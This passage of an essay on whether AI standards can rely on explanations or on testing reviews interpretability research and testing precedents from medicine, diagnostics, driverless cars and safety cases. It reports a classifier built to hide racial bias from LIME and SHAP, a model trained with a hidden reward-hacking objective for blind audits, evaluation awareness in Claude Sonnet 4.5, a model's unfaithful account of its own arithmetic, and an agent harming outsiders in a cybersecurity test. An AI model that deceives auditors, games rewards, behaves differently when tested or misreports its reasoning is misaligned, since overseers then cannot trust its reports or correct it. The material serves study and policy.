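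The first concerned saliency maps, the coloured overlays mentioned earlier. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the network's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. The two-pixel network described earlier scored a picture as 3a − 2b, so its gradient is 3 for the first pixel and −2 for the second. These are the network's weights, so a network with different weights gets a different map.

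In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps explain what a network has learned. If a map does, replacing the network's weights with random numbers should change it. The researchers took trained networks, including a large one for photographs, and randomised the weights layer by layer from output to input, drawing new maps at each stage.

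The plain gradient maps and those from a method called GradCAM changed, but the maps from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM did not, even after everything the network had learned was gone. With two other methods, the outline of the bird in one photograph was still visible after several blocks of layers had lost their training. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, became unrelated to the original almost at once, and a person looking at the picture could easily have missed this.

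In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training pictures, so that a network could only memorise them. The networks learned more than 95% of the shuffled labels and did no better than guessing on new pictures. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits.

Adebayo and colleagues found that the failing maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. The maps looked convincing because they showed where the object was, and people expect a good classifier to rely on the object. An inspector who judged the maps by eye would have approved an explanation of a network with randomised weights.

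*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results of randomisation tests depend on the pictures used. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed on pictures constructed to contain two objects, only one of which determined the label. The paper also notes that the correct map for an ordinary photograph is unknown. Passing a randomisation test therefore shows only that a map depends on the model in some way, though failing one is more informative, at least for the kind of picture tested.

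### LIME and SHAP explanations of a racist classifier

The second experiment involved deliberate deception. LIME and SHAP are tools that explain a single decision without looking inside the model. They make many altered copies of the input, record the model's answer to each, and fit a simple formula to the answers. If f is the model, g the simple formula and x′ an altered copy, both tools look for the g that makes this total as small as possible:

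Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² π(x′) + Ω(g)

The squared term is the formula's error on each copy. The weight π(x′) is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω(g) penalises complicated formulas. The coefficients of g serve as the explanation. A large coefficient on income suggests that income mattered.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, noticed that the altered copies of data these methods use look unlike real data. For example, adding random noise to every entry in a defendant's record produces a record that no court would hold. A model can learn to tell the two apart, much as a car can be programmed to detect an emissions test.

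"Fooling LIME and SHAP" describes a classifier with three parts. In the test on court records, the first part labelled defendants high-risk purely because they were African American. The second used only an irrelevant feature. The third judged whether a record was real or an altered copy, and sent real records to the first part and altered copies to the second. The classifier therefore discriminated against real people, while LIME and SHAP, which work by testing altered copies, mostly explained the harmless second part.

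The researchers tried this on three datasets, holding back a tenth of each for the evaluation:

| Data | Biased feature | LIME explanations that blamed the harmless feature | SHAP explanations that no longer put the biased feature first | Agreement of the SHAP version with the openly biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 Florida defendants | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| 1,994 US communities | Racial make-up | 100% | 100% | 75% |
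| 1,000 German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

In one defendant's LIME explanation, the coefficient for race went from −0.42 to zero, and the irrelevant feature went from zero to 0.42.

SHAP was harder to deceive. The last column shows that the classifier built to fool SHAP had to discriminate less, whereas the one built to fool LIME agreed with the biased model every time. When the harmless part used two irrelevant features instead of one, the SHAP attack worked on only 67% of defendants and 71% of communities. A classifier designed to fool LIME failed to fool SHAP, so an assessor who kept the choice of tool secret would have had some protection. Researchers have since looked for stronger defences, for example in *SHLIME* (2025).

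This was an attack by a dishonest maker, so it provides little evidence of how often the tools mislead people who use them on honest models. But conformity assessment has to work even when the maker has a reason to cheat. A simple comparison of this classifier's predictions for African American and other defendants on real records would have shown that it labelled everyone in one group high-risk and nobody in the other. A standard that accepted the LIME explanation in place of that comparison would have made the assessment worse.

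### Looking for the computation itself

LIME and SHAP treat the model as a black box. Mechanistic interpretability, which has attracted most of the recent effort, tries to find the steps a network carries out. The main obstacle is that a single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so its activity means little by itself. To get around this, researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first one's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. They hope each feature stands for one recognisable idea.

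Circuit tracing goes further and maps how features influence one another as a model answers a prompt. Researchers build an approximate copy of the model out of such features, graph the influences, and check the graph by suppressing or swapping features in the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in 2025 on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas appeared between the question and the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a coloured overlay, because the explanation predicted the result of an experiment.

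The same work gives good reason to distrust a "why did you just do that?" button. The model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The reply was plausible, but it did not describe the computation they had traced.

The researchers estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they present are success cases. The estimate reflects their own judgement of what was satisfying, not a measured accuracy. Each graph covers one prompt, so even a good one doesn't show how the model will handle another. A committee could hardly require a method that its own inventors find unsatisfying for most prompts.

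Results on sparse autoencoders have been mixed. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team described trying to detect harmful intent in users' requests from a model's internal activity. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the raw activity, did better than classifiers that used the autoencoder's features, and the team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, lists several known faults, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that differ when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random starting point. The last fault is a problem for a standard because two competent laboratories could examine the same model and list different features.

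The probe's success suggests a more modest use of internal measurements, for detection rather than explanation. An assessor can measure how often a probe misses and how often it raises a false alarm, as with any other detector.

### Audits with a known answer

A blind audit tests an investigation in a similar way. Someone plants a flaw in a model, and investigators who do not know what it is try to find it. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in the automatic scoring system used in its training. The model did whatever it predicted the system would reward, even when users would not want it, so it might add chocolate to a recipe where it did not belong. Three of the four teams that investigated had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only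 send prompts and read the answers, and did not find it.

That result is encouraging, and it supports the EU code's requirement that outside evaluators get deep access to a model. It is weaker evidence for interpretability specifically. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tried ordinary prompting, so it is unclear how they would have done with the autoencoders alone. The exercise also involved only one model and one flaw, and the teams knew there was something to look for, which an assessor of a new product would not know.

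Developers have also begun to report internal measurements when they release a model. For the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, in September 2025, Anthropic identified internal activity associated with the model recognising that it was being tested, suppressed that activity, and repeated some of its safety tests. Some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This result bears directly on evaluation awareness, and tests of outputs alone could not have produced it. But suppressing internal activity may also disturb other things in the network, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurement without the model's weights.

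By November 2026, researchers still had no settled way of judging interpretability results. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework with five dimensions for evaluating interpretability claims, and cite recent calls for such claims to be reproducible and falsifiable. They think it is unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests handle badly. They also list false confidence based on partial or incorrect understanding as a risk.

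The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) also describes techniques for explaining model outputs as unreliable. They require major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. Computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. According to the report, weak interpretability makes it harder to design safety testing standards and oversight measures, and to assign liability when a system causes harm.

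### Should a standard require explanations anyway?

People who favour requiring explanations now can point out that an explanation can improve a test without being complete or even very reliable. Suppose an overlay for the factory classifier highlights the floor around a worker's feet, so the tester tries a green floor. If the classifier starts missing people, the tester has found a dangerous fault that nobody had thought to look for. If it doesn't, the overlay was wrong and the tester has spent an afternoon on it. Since the choice of conditions to test is one of the weakest points of current standards, even a method that is right a quarter of the time could be worth having.

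IEEE 7001's drafters also argue for the standard on the grounds that a demanding requirement encourages makers to build features they would otherwise leave out. The best examples are logs and access for investigators. Makers can already provide both, and if no log was kept, investigators can't recover one later.

The opposing argument is that if makers must supply an explanation and assessors cannot tell a true one from a false one, the requirement will reward the most convincing explanations. Researchers have often made the same mistake. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that they frequently judge explanation methods by asking users how much they trust the system, and that better measures of transparency are needed. False explanations can also raise trust. Winfield and colleagues cite an experiment in which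 data scientists who received interpretability tools became over-confident in a model. Most inspectors have less relevant training than those data scientists.

The ISO/IEC rule that requirements must be objectively verifiable also supports the opponents' case, because "The provider shall explain the system's decisions" meets that rule only if someone can tell whether an explanation is correct.

Much of this disagreement depends on how explanations are used. Most of the benefits come from using them to suggest tests, and most of the harms from accepting them in place of tests, so a committee could allow the first use and forbid the second. It might require a provider who relies on an explanation to state what it predicts and then test the prediction. For example, if a provider says that a classifier responds to the outline of a person, repainting the floor should make no difference, and an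 assessor can check that without any view on how neural networks work. The researchers did something close to this when they swapped Texas for California. This requirement would not catch every false explanation, since one can pass several tests and fail the next, but it would remove most of the benefit to providers of offering one that merely sounds good.

If a provider wants an explanation to count for more than that, the method behind it needs a track record. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reflects a growing interest in assessing understanding as evidence in its own right. Blind audits seem the most promising way to build a track record. Laboratories could plant flaws in a range of models, apply the method, and publish how often it finds them and how often it reports flaws in sound models. Planted flaws may be easier to find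 than those that arise by accident in training, so a good score would still need to be discounted somewhat, and nobody yet knows by how much.

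## Where testing has stood in for explanation in other technologies

Some people argue that passing tests is enough, so standards committees need not wait for better explanation methods. They often point out that doctors already prescribe drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. Regulators and researchers have followed some of these drugs for years after approval, so there is a record of how well the tests before approval predicted their safety.

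### An epilepsy drug with an unknown mechanism

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved felbamate, an epilepsy drug, in 1993. According to the drug's label, how it prevented seizures was unknown. The evidence that it worked came from randomised trials. In one, 73 people with Lennox-Gastaut syndrome, a severe epilepsy that begins in childhood, took either felbamate or a placebo. Atonic seizures, in which a person suddenly loses muscle tone and may fall, became 34% less frequent with felbamate and 9% less frequent with the placebo.

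In a randomised trial, researchers assign the drug by chance, so the two groups differ only by chance in age, severity of illness and everything else, including factors nobody has thought of. If the drug group does better by more than chance can plausibly explain, the drug is the cause. Researchers can draw this conclusion without understanding brain chemistry. But the result is an average for the people in the trial, so it does not show which patients will benefit or how the drug affects people the researchers excluded.

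Doctors can apply the result of a drug trial to later patients because every tablet contains the same molecule, and because those patients have the same illness, take similar doses and have bodies much like the participants'. The manufacturer can check the tablets by testing each batch. The similarity of the patients is an assumption, though a well-supported one.

The trials of felbamate missed a serious danger. About a year after approval, more than 100,000 people had taken the drug, and doctors had reported about ten cases of aplastic anaemia, an often fatal condition in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells. In August 1994 the FDA and the manufacturer urged doctors to take most patients off the drug, and reports of liver failure followed. A later analysis put the rate of aplastic anaemia at about 127 per million users, with a plausible range of 27 to 209. The usual rate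 is around 2 per million people a year.

A trial of ordinary size would probably have missed this. At 127 cases per million, researchers who gave the drug to 3,000 people would have a 68% chance of seeing no cases at all. They would need about 24,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Felbamate is still available, but only for people whose epilepsy is severe enough to justify the risk. Chemists later traced the likely cause to a reactive substance that the body makes from felbamate. That finding let them design a variant meant to avoid the substance, which they could not have done from case counts alone.

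Doctors noticed the problem quickly because aplastic anaemia is so rare that ten cases stood out. A drug that causes more of a common illness is much harder to detect. Rofecoxib, a painkiller with a well-studied mechanism, was on the market from 1999 to 2004, and tens of millions of people took it. A doctor who saw one more heart attack in an older patient had little reason to blame a painkiller, so it took another randomised trial to establish the risk. In that trial of 2,586 people, 46 of those taking the drug had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events, compared with 26 of those taking a placebo, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug.

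### A performance standard for HIV tests

The EU specification for HIV tests comes about as close as a standard can to judging a product by results alone. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2022) covers the diagnostics in the highest risk class, including those used to screen donated blood. The European Commission wrote it because no harmonised standard covered some of the legal requirements for these products. According to the Commission's *Common specifications*, manufacturers must follow such a document or show that their own solution is at least as safe and performs at least as well.

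Its main figures for tests that detect antibodies to HIV are these:

| Specimens | Standard laboratory test | Rapid test |
|---|---|---|
| Positive for HIV-1 | At least 400, all detected | At least 400, all detected |
| Positive for HIV-2 | At least 100, all detected | At least 100, all detected |
| Unselected blood donors | At least 5,000, with 99.5% or more correctly negative | At least 1,000, with 99% or more correctly negative |
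| Hospital patients | At least 200, any limitations identified | At least 200, any limitations identified |

A test's sensitivity is the share of infected people it detects, and its specificity is the share of uninfected people it correctly clears. Manufacturers must include difficult specimens, so the 500 positive specimens are not a random sample. If they were, detecting all of them would support a claim, by the zero-failure formula, that the test misses fewer than 1 infected person in 167. A test that just reached the required specificity of 99.5% would flag 5,000 of every million uninfected donors. Laboratories therefore follow up a positive result with a confirmatory test, which has its own requirements, including no false positives among at least 200 donors.

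Self-tests have to pass further trials because some results depend on the user. At least 100 laypeople must read a range of results, including weak positives. At least 200 people who know they are infected, and 400 who do not know their status, must use the test themselves.

The specification also shows how a committee can set a pass mark without knowing what number is achievable. It requires that sensitivity for infections at a very early stage "represent the state of the art". That wording is vague on its own, but manufacturers must test their product side by side with a state-of-the-art device that already carries the CE mark, so an assessor can see whether the new one does worse.

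Very little of this concerns how a test works. Biology mainly affects the choice of specimens. Manufacturers must include at least three specimens of every available HIV-1 subtype, because a test that recognises one subtype may miss another. They must follow patients through the early weeks of infection, when antibodies are starting to appear, and include blood from pregnant women, recently vaccinated people and people with related infections, which can cause false positives. One clause also fixes part of the design by requiring tests that screen donated blood for the virus's genetic material to look for two separate regions of HIV-1, in case one fails.

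A committee could easily copy this format for the factory camera, requiring it to detect people in all 500 pictures of them and testing it on 5,000 pictures of an empty floor. But the committee would struggle to write an equivalent of the list of HIV subtypes. Virologists know how HIV varies and how antibodies develop, so they know where a test is likely to fail.

After approval, the manufacturer must still run each batch of a first-line test on at least 100 negative specimens before releasing it. According to BSI's *Rollout of EU Reference Laboratories (EURL) for IVDR Class D devices*, the EU designated five reference laboratories in 2023 to verify the performance of certain tests and check batches, and added more from May 2026. When the Commission consulted on the draft, the trade body MedTech Europe objected that some of the required specimens were very hard to obtain, but MedTech Dive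 reports that the Commission kept the disputed parts.

### Waymo's crash record

In 2024, Pouget and Zuhdi used driverless cars to illustrate how hard it is to predict from tests what an AI system will do in new situations. Waymo's and Cruise's cars had unacceptable accidents even after extensive test driving. Much more evidence is now available for at least one of the companies.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It publishes its crash rates in five US urban areas alongside estimates for human drivers:

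| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The figures include crashes that other drivers caused. The first row implies that Waymo had about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the rate is uncertain, but even the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, about 9 crashes, would put Waymo's rate some 85% below that of human drivers.

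Waymo took its own crash data from the reports that companies must file with the US road safety agency, NHTSA, and the human crash data from police records for ordinary cars on similar roads in the same areas, leaving out freeways. It then adjusted the human rates for location, since its taxis spend more time in busy districts where crashes are more common. Waymo also raised the human injury rate because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without this increase, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

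Other differences are harder to correct. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* reports Waymo's warnings that its cities get almost no snow and that the comparison does not account for every difference, such as the time of day. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of the company's miles in California carry no passenger. An empty taxi has nobody inside to injure, which lowers its injury rate however well it drives. Empty miles cannot explain the whole result, because injuries to pedestrians, who are outside the car, were also 93% lower.

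Test results also depend on what the system is compared with. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo compares cars full of expensive sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. Waymo's lower accident rate may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. The objection is fair if the claim is that the software drives better than an attentive person in a new car, but it matters less to a pedestrian, who shares the road with the average fleet.

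The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. IIHS researchers read the crash reports for Waymo's driverless cars and counted 64 crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The injury crash rate was 81% lower overall, very close to Waymo's own figure.

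Two analyses with different methods thus both found that these cars injure fewer people, but neither shows much about deaths. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* notes that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to report fatal crashes separately. Its total of 271 million miles is close to the 275 million death-free miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but Waymo's miles have not been death-free. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died when another car hit him.

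The record also combines many versions of the software. It is good evidence that Waymo's way of developing, testing and releasing its cars has worked so far, but weaker evidence about the next version. It could not have justified the first driverless trips, because it did not yet exist. Waymo treats these figures as a check after deployment and relies on a separate safety case to decide whether its cars are ready.

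IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo voluntarily discloses its mileage. IIHS president David Harkey said the current data collection system is not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted the first worldwide rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and show, through simulation, track tests and road trials, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. They must also record safety data and monitor their vehicles in service.

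The rules do not define "a competent human driver" numerically. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft has no single performance metric. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the drafters relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. They judged continued observation more useful than a fixed examination for a product that meets endless different situations.

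There are two texts: a global technical regulation, and UN Regulation 185, under which authorities approve vehicles. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries on 30 July, and they have six months to object. If no more than a fifth object, it takes effect at the end of January 2027.

Countries are already discussing its gaps. In papers from autumn 2026 listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements have no provision for assessing them. Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to choosing the manoeuvre. Such systems adapt well and rely less on detailed maps, but investigators may be unable to find the root cause of an accident. The Netherlands proposed regulating AI in vehicles through a management system, with no AI test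 procedures for each product and no new approval for each model update. That would be convenient for a company that updates its software often, but crash records and test results from before an update would then have to serve as evidence for a changed product.

### AI medical devices at new hospitals

The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, many of them for reading scans. It cleared most of them after the makers showed that they were substantially equivalent to devices already on sale. Showing this often involves testing the model on stored images with known diagnoses, and does not usually require a randomised trial.

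If a later change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the maker must apply to the FDA again. Repeating this after every round of retraining would be slow, so in 2022 Congress allowed makers to get a "predetermined change control plan" approved in advance. According to the FDA's guidance of December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, the data and tests the maker will use for each one, the results the new version must achieve, and the risks. The maker can then release a version that meets the plan without a new application. This works only if the maker can specify the change beforehand, as when retraining on images from a new brand of scanner.

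Makers must also report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to, generally within 30 days. This works when the failure is obvious, as when a pump stops working. But if a model misses a tumour, the doctor may miss it too, and then nobody will connect the patient's later illness with the software.

A diagnostic model can be much less accurate at a hospital that supplied no training data. In a 2018 study of 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems, Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen sick patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A network trained on X-rays from two of the systems scored 0.93 on new patients from those systems and 0.82 on patients from the third. Networks could also identify the hospital system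 an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Pneumonia was much more common in one system than another, so identifying the system was a useful shortcut for predicting the disease.

Wong and colleagues found a larger gap in 2021, when they checked a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals received the model with their record-keeping software, and the FDA had not reviewed it. The developer had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but they measured 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. The model raised alerts for 18% of stays but missed 67% of patients who developed sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by then, and any of them could have run the same check on records they already held.

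### When testing was enough

Testing worked best in these cases when several conditions held:

1. **The product stayed the same, or someone tested each change.** Felbamate is always the same molecule, and laboratories check HIV tests batch by batch.
2. **Testers knew the range of uses and could sample it.** Blood donors in the trials of an HIV test are much like later donors. The pneumonia network lost accuracy because patients and images at the third hospital system were different.
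3. **Failures were mostly independent.** One patient's reaction to felbamate did not make the next patient's more likely.
4. **Each failure did limited harm.** Aplastic anaemia is terrible for the patient, but it does not spread. A society can discover the problem after ten cases and stop.
5. **People noticed failures, knew how many uses there had been, and could withdraw the product.** Doctors reported the felbamate cases and the FDA acted within weeks or months. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service to improve how its cars handle construction sites, although NHTSA's data showed no such incidents in Phoenix.

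The third condition is easy to underestimate. At a million uses a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 means about ten failures a day. A product that works perfectly for 270 years and then fails every user on one day would have the same average. Waymo's cars meet different situations but share their software, so their failures fall somewhere between these two patterns. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out, and many of the cars stopped at the same time.

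The factory camera that detects people near a press can meet most of the conditions, with some work. Its maker can freeze the weights and repeat the tests after any retraining. The camera covers only one place, so its range of uses is narrow, but the factory has to test again when the paint, lights or uniforms change. Its failures are less independent. Every copy has the same blind spots, and if the camera cannot detect someone in a green overall, it will miss that person every day. The harm is limited to whoever is near the press, and a light barrier can reduce it further. Reporting is harder because a miss that injures nobody leaves no trace. Adding a second sensor and logging every case where the two differ would reveal misses before an accident did.

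Testing is a much weaker substitute for explanation when the technology is a general-purpose AI agent. Its developer can freeze the model, but the websites, files and tools it works with will still change, and users give it new instructions every day. Nobody can draw a representative sample of its future tasks, because people keep inventing new ones and some look for ways to make it misbehave. A trick that works on one copy will probably work on the others, so failures across copies are far from independent.

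The harm depends mostly on what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that drafts letters that a person reviews before sending can do little damage with one mistake. An agent with internet access can harm outsiders, as one did in AISI's cybersecurity test. An agent that controls payments or power equipment could cause a loss too large to accept for the sake of learning from it.

Withdrawal is the only condition that an agent can meet better than a drug can. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off everywhere within minutes, and it knows how many tasks the model has carried out. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the company can't switch off their copies or count the tasks those copies carry out. Either way, someone has to notice the failure first. AISI learned of its incident from unusual network traffic, but an ordinary user whose agent did something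 similar might never find out.

These conditions apply to a particular use of a model, not to the model itself. If a company uses the same agent only to copy figures from invoices into a table, with no internet access and a clerk checking the totals, that use comes close to meeting all five. A standard could therefore accept test evidence for that use but not for the agent as a whole.

### Do medicines really lack an explanation?

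One can object that medicines are a doubtful precedent for AI systems because so much is known about the biology involved. Before anyone took the epilepsy drug felbamate, researchers knew its chemical structure and had tested it on animals. Pharmacologists could study how the body breaks it down and how it affects the levels of other epilepsy drugs. Drug researchers lacked one part of the explanation, while the developers of a neural network lack most of it.

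Supporters of testing can reply that biological knowledge has often been wrong about whether a drug works. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved, although researchers had reasons to expect each of them to succeed. In the 1980s doctors gave encainide and flecainide to people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack. Extra heartbeats predicted sudden death, so drugs that suppressed them were expected to save lives. In a randomised trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took the drugs died within an average of ten months, against 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The reasoning behind the treatment was convincing and partly correct, and only the trial revealed that the drugs were killing patients.

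The reply is right that a good trial can establish what a drug does without an explanation, and can overrule a bad explanation, but it doesn't address why the result applies to anyone outside the trial. Doctors everywhere stopped giving those drugs to such patients because one person's heart works much like another's. That is biological knowledge, even if nobody could say exactly why the patients died. Pouget and Zuhdi's comparison of machine learning with the human body fails here because bodies share a common design, while two networks with the same test score may rely on entirely different cues, and a retrained network may not rely on the same cues as before.

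Without that knowledge, users of AI have to do more testing in the setting where they intend to use the system. A hospital can run an X-ray model on a few hundred of its own recent scans before relying on it, and repeat the check when it buys a new scanner. The user of a general-purpose agent would have to run an equivalent test for every new kind of task.

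## Safety cases as a way to argue from incomplete understanding

A hospital that has tested an X-ray model on a few hundred of its own scans still has to decide whether the results justify relying on it for future patients. In several industries, people facing such a decision write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases to support certification for more than fifty years, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025).

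*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test report, establishes a fact. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. A safety case may also list defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or a step in the argument might not hold.

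### A small case for a medical assistant

Suppose a clinic wants a language model to answer patients' questions by text message. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a physician-led team put 222 questions to four chatbots and judged between 5% and 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Developers have since replaced those models, so the clinic needs results for its own model.

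The clinic's main claim might be that, over the next six months, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the assistant's answers to adults with minor illnesses will be unsafe. It defines an unsafe answer as one that could lead a patient to delay urgent care or take something harmful. The claim rests on three narrower ones, shown here with invented evidence:

| Narrower claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant passes all other questions to a nurse | It passed on all 1,000 test messages about children, pregnancy and emergencies | A parent may not mention that the patient is a child |
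| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its answers are unsafe | Two doctors found nothing unsafe in 3,000 answers to questions drawn at random from last year's messages | Patients may write differently to a machine than to a nurse |
| Staff will notice if the answers get worse, and switch it off | Nurses check 200 random answers a week, and staff switched it off within ten minutes in a drill | A weekly check of 200 answers may miss a rare fault |

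The clinic can quantify the last doubt. If the rate of unsafe answers rose to 1 in 100, the nurses would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one unsafe answer within a week. If it rose only to 1 in 500, still twice the limit, their chance would be 33%.

The second row contains the step from tested to untested use. By the zero-failure bound, 3,000 safe answers support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for questions like last year's. But the claim is about questions patients have yet to ask, so the clinic has to assume that these will resemble the old ones in every way that affects the model's answers. Unlike an engineer who extends a valve test to another pressure, the clinic has no equation for this step, so it can't fully check the assumption. Lee and colleagues class this step as inductive reasoning, which depends on how representative the tests are and cannot guarantee future behaviour.

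Once the clinic has written the premise down, a sceptic can challenge it. The tests used single questions, but patients will reply to the answers, and a conversation could run to 30 messages. The model's supplier may update it without telling the clinic. Doctors who check one answer at a time may also miss harm that builds up slowly. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026) warns that the psychological risks of chatbots include subtle, long-term patterns that current safeguards are not designed to detect, and that developers have dealt with specific failures only after they appeared in real use.

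The clinic can respond to each doubt by testing more, narrowing the claim or adding a safeguard. For example, it could limit patients to one question at a time, or use a contract that forbids unannounced updates. It can also accept a doubt and record who accepted it.

### Standards that already use safety cases

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 sets minimum requirements for the structure and contents of an assurance case for any kind of system. The case must include a top-level claim, the argument for it, the evidence and the assumptions. The standard sets no requirements for their quality, so the clinic's case could conform even if its 3,000 questions were badly chosen.

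UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the US safety organisation UL, covers autonomous products such as driverless cars. The maker must write a safety case and have it independently assessed. The standard lists topics the case has to address, including machine learning, and common mistakes in arguing about them. An assessor can use the list to spot a missing topic. But UL 4600 doesn't set pass marks for a vehicle's performance, so the maker has to justify the limits it sets.

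Older standards, such as EN 50129 for railways and ISO 26262 for cars, also use safety cases (Hobbs, *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, 2015). The UK Ministry of Defence requires them from all its contractors (*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, 2018).

Two inspectors can easily agree that a safety case exists and has all the required parts, but they may well disagree about whether its argument is convincing. Some researchers have tried to calculate a degree of confidence in the conclusion, but a NASA report found little evidence that any of the proposed methods would give trustworthy results in practice. A standard that requires a safety case therefore still depends on the judgement of whoever reads the case.

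### Measurements that two laboratories can repeat

The evidence in a safety case is more useful if someone else can reproduce it, but a model may answer the same question differently each time. Bisconti and Galisai propose that standards require stable measured properties instead of identical outputs. Suppose two laboratories put the same 2,000 questions to the clinic's assistant. Few answers match word for word, but one laboratory judges 1.1% of them incomplete and the other 1.3%. If the standard allows a difference of half a percentage point, the laboratories have reproduced the result.

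Laboratories would first take a baseline measurement under fixed settings and software versions, then vary the conditions to reflect real use. They would report how much the results vary between runs and between types of hardware. Providers could supply a ready-made test environment so that outsiders can repeat the work. But if no question mentions a certain symptom, two laboratories running the same test will both miss a dangerous answer about it.

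A sector standard for clinical software could then set a minimum share of urgent cases that a system must recognise, and require its confidence estimates to be equally reliable across patient groups. Where nobody knows the right threshold, Bisconti and Galisai suggest releasing the system in stages, with monitoring for early signs of harm. They propose that providers keep the whole argument in an assurance case and update it after each retraining. They do not apply the proposal to an actual product.

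### Reusable arguments, and a case about government tenders

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and related arguments. Authors often claimed that a system was no worse than another without saying whether anyone had shown the other to be safe. Many did not state how recent, independent or repeatable their evidence had to be. At most a tenth of the studies connected claims to monitoring after release.

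To make such omissions harder, the team offers four reusable patterns:

- For risks that developers discover only through testing, the author explains each one, describes the fix and measures the risk that remains.
- For tasks without a known right answer, the author compares the system with the process it would replace.
- For systems that keep changing, the author compares each version with the last and sets limits that trigger a new review.
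- For decisions with several numerical limits, the author fixes in advance how to combine them and which takes priority.

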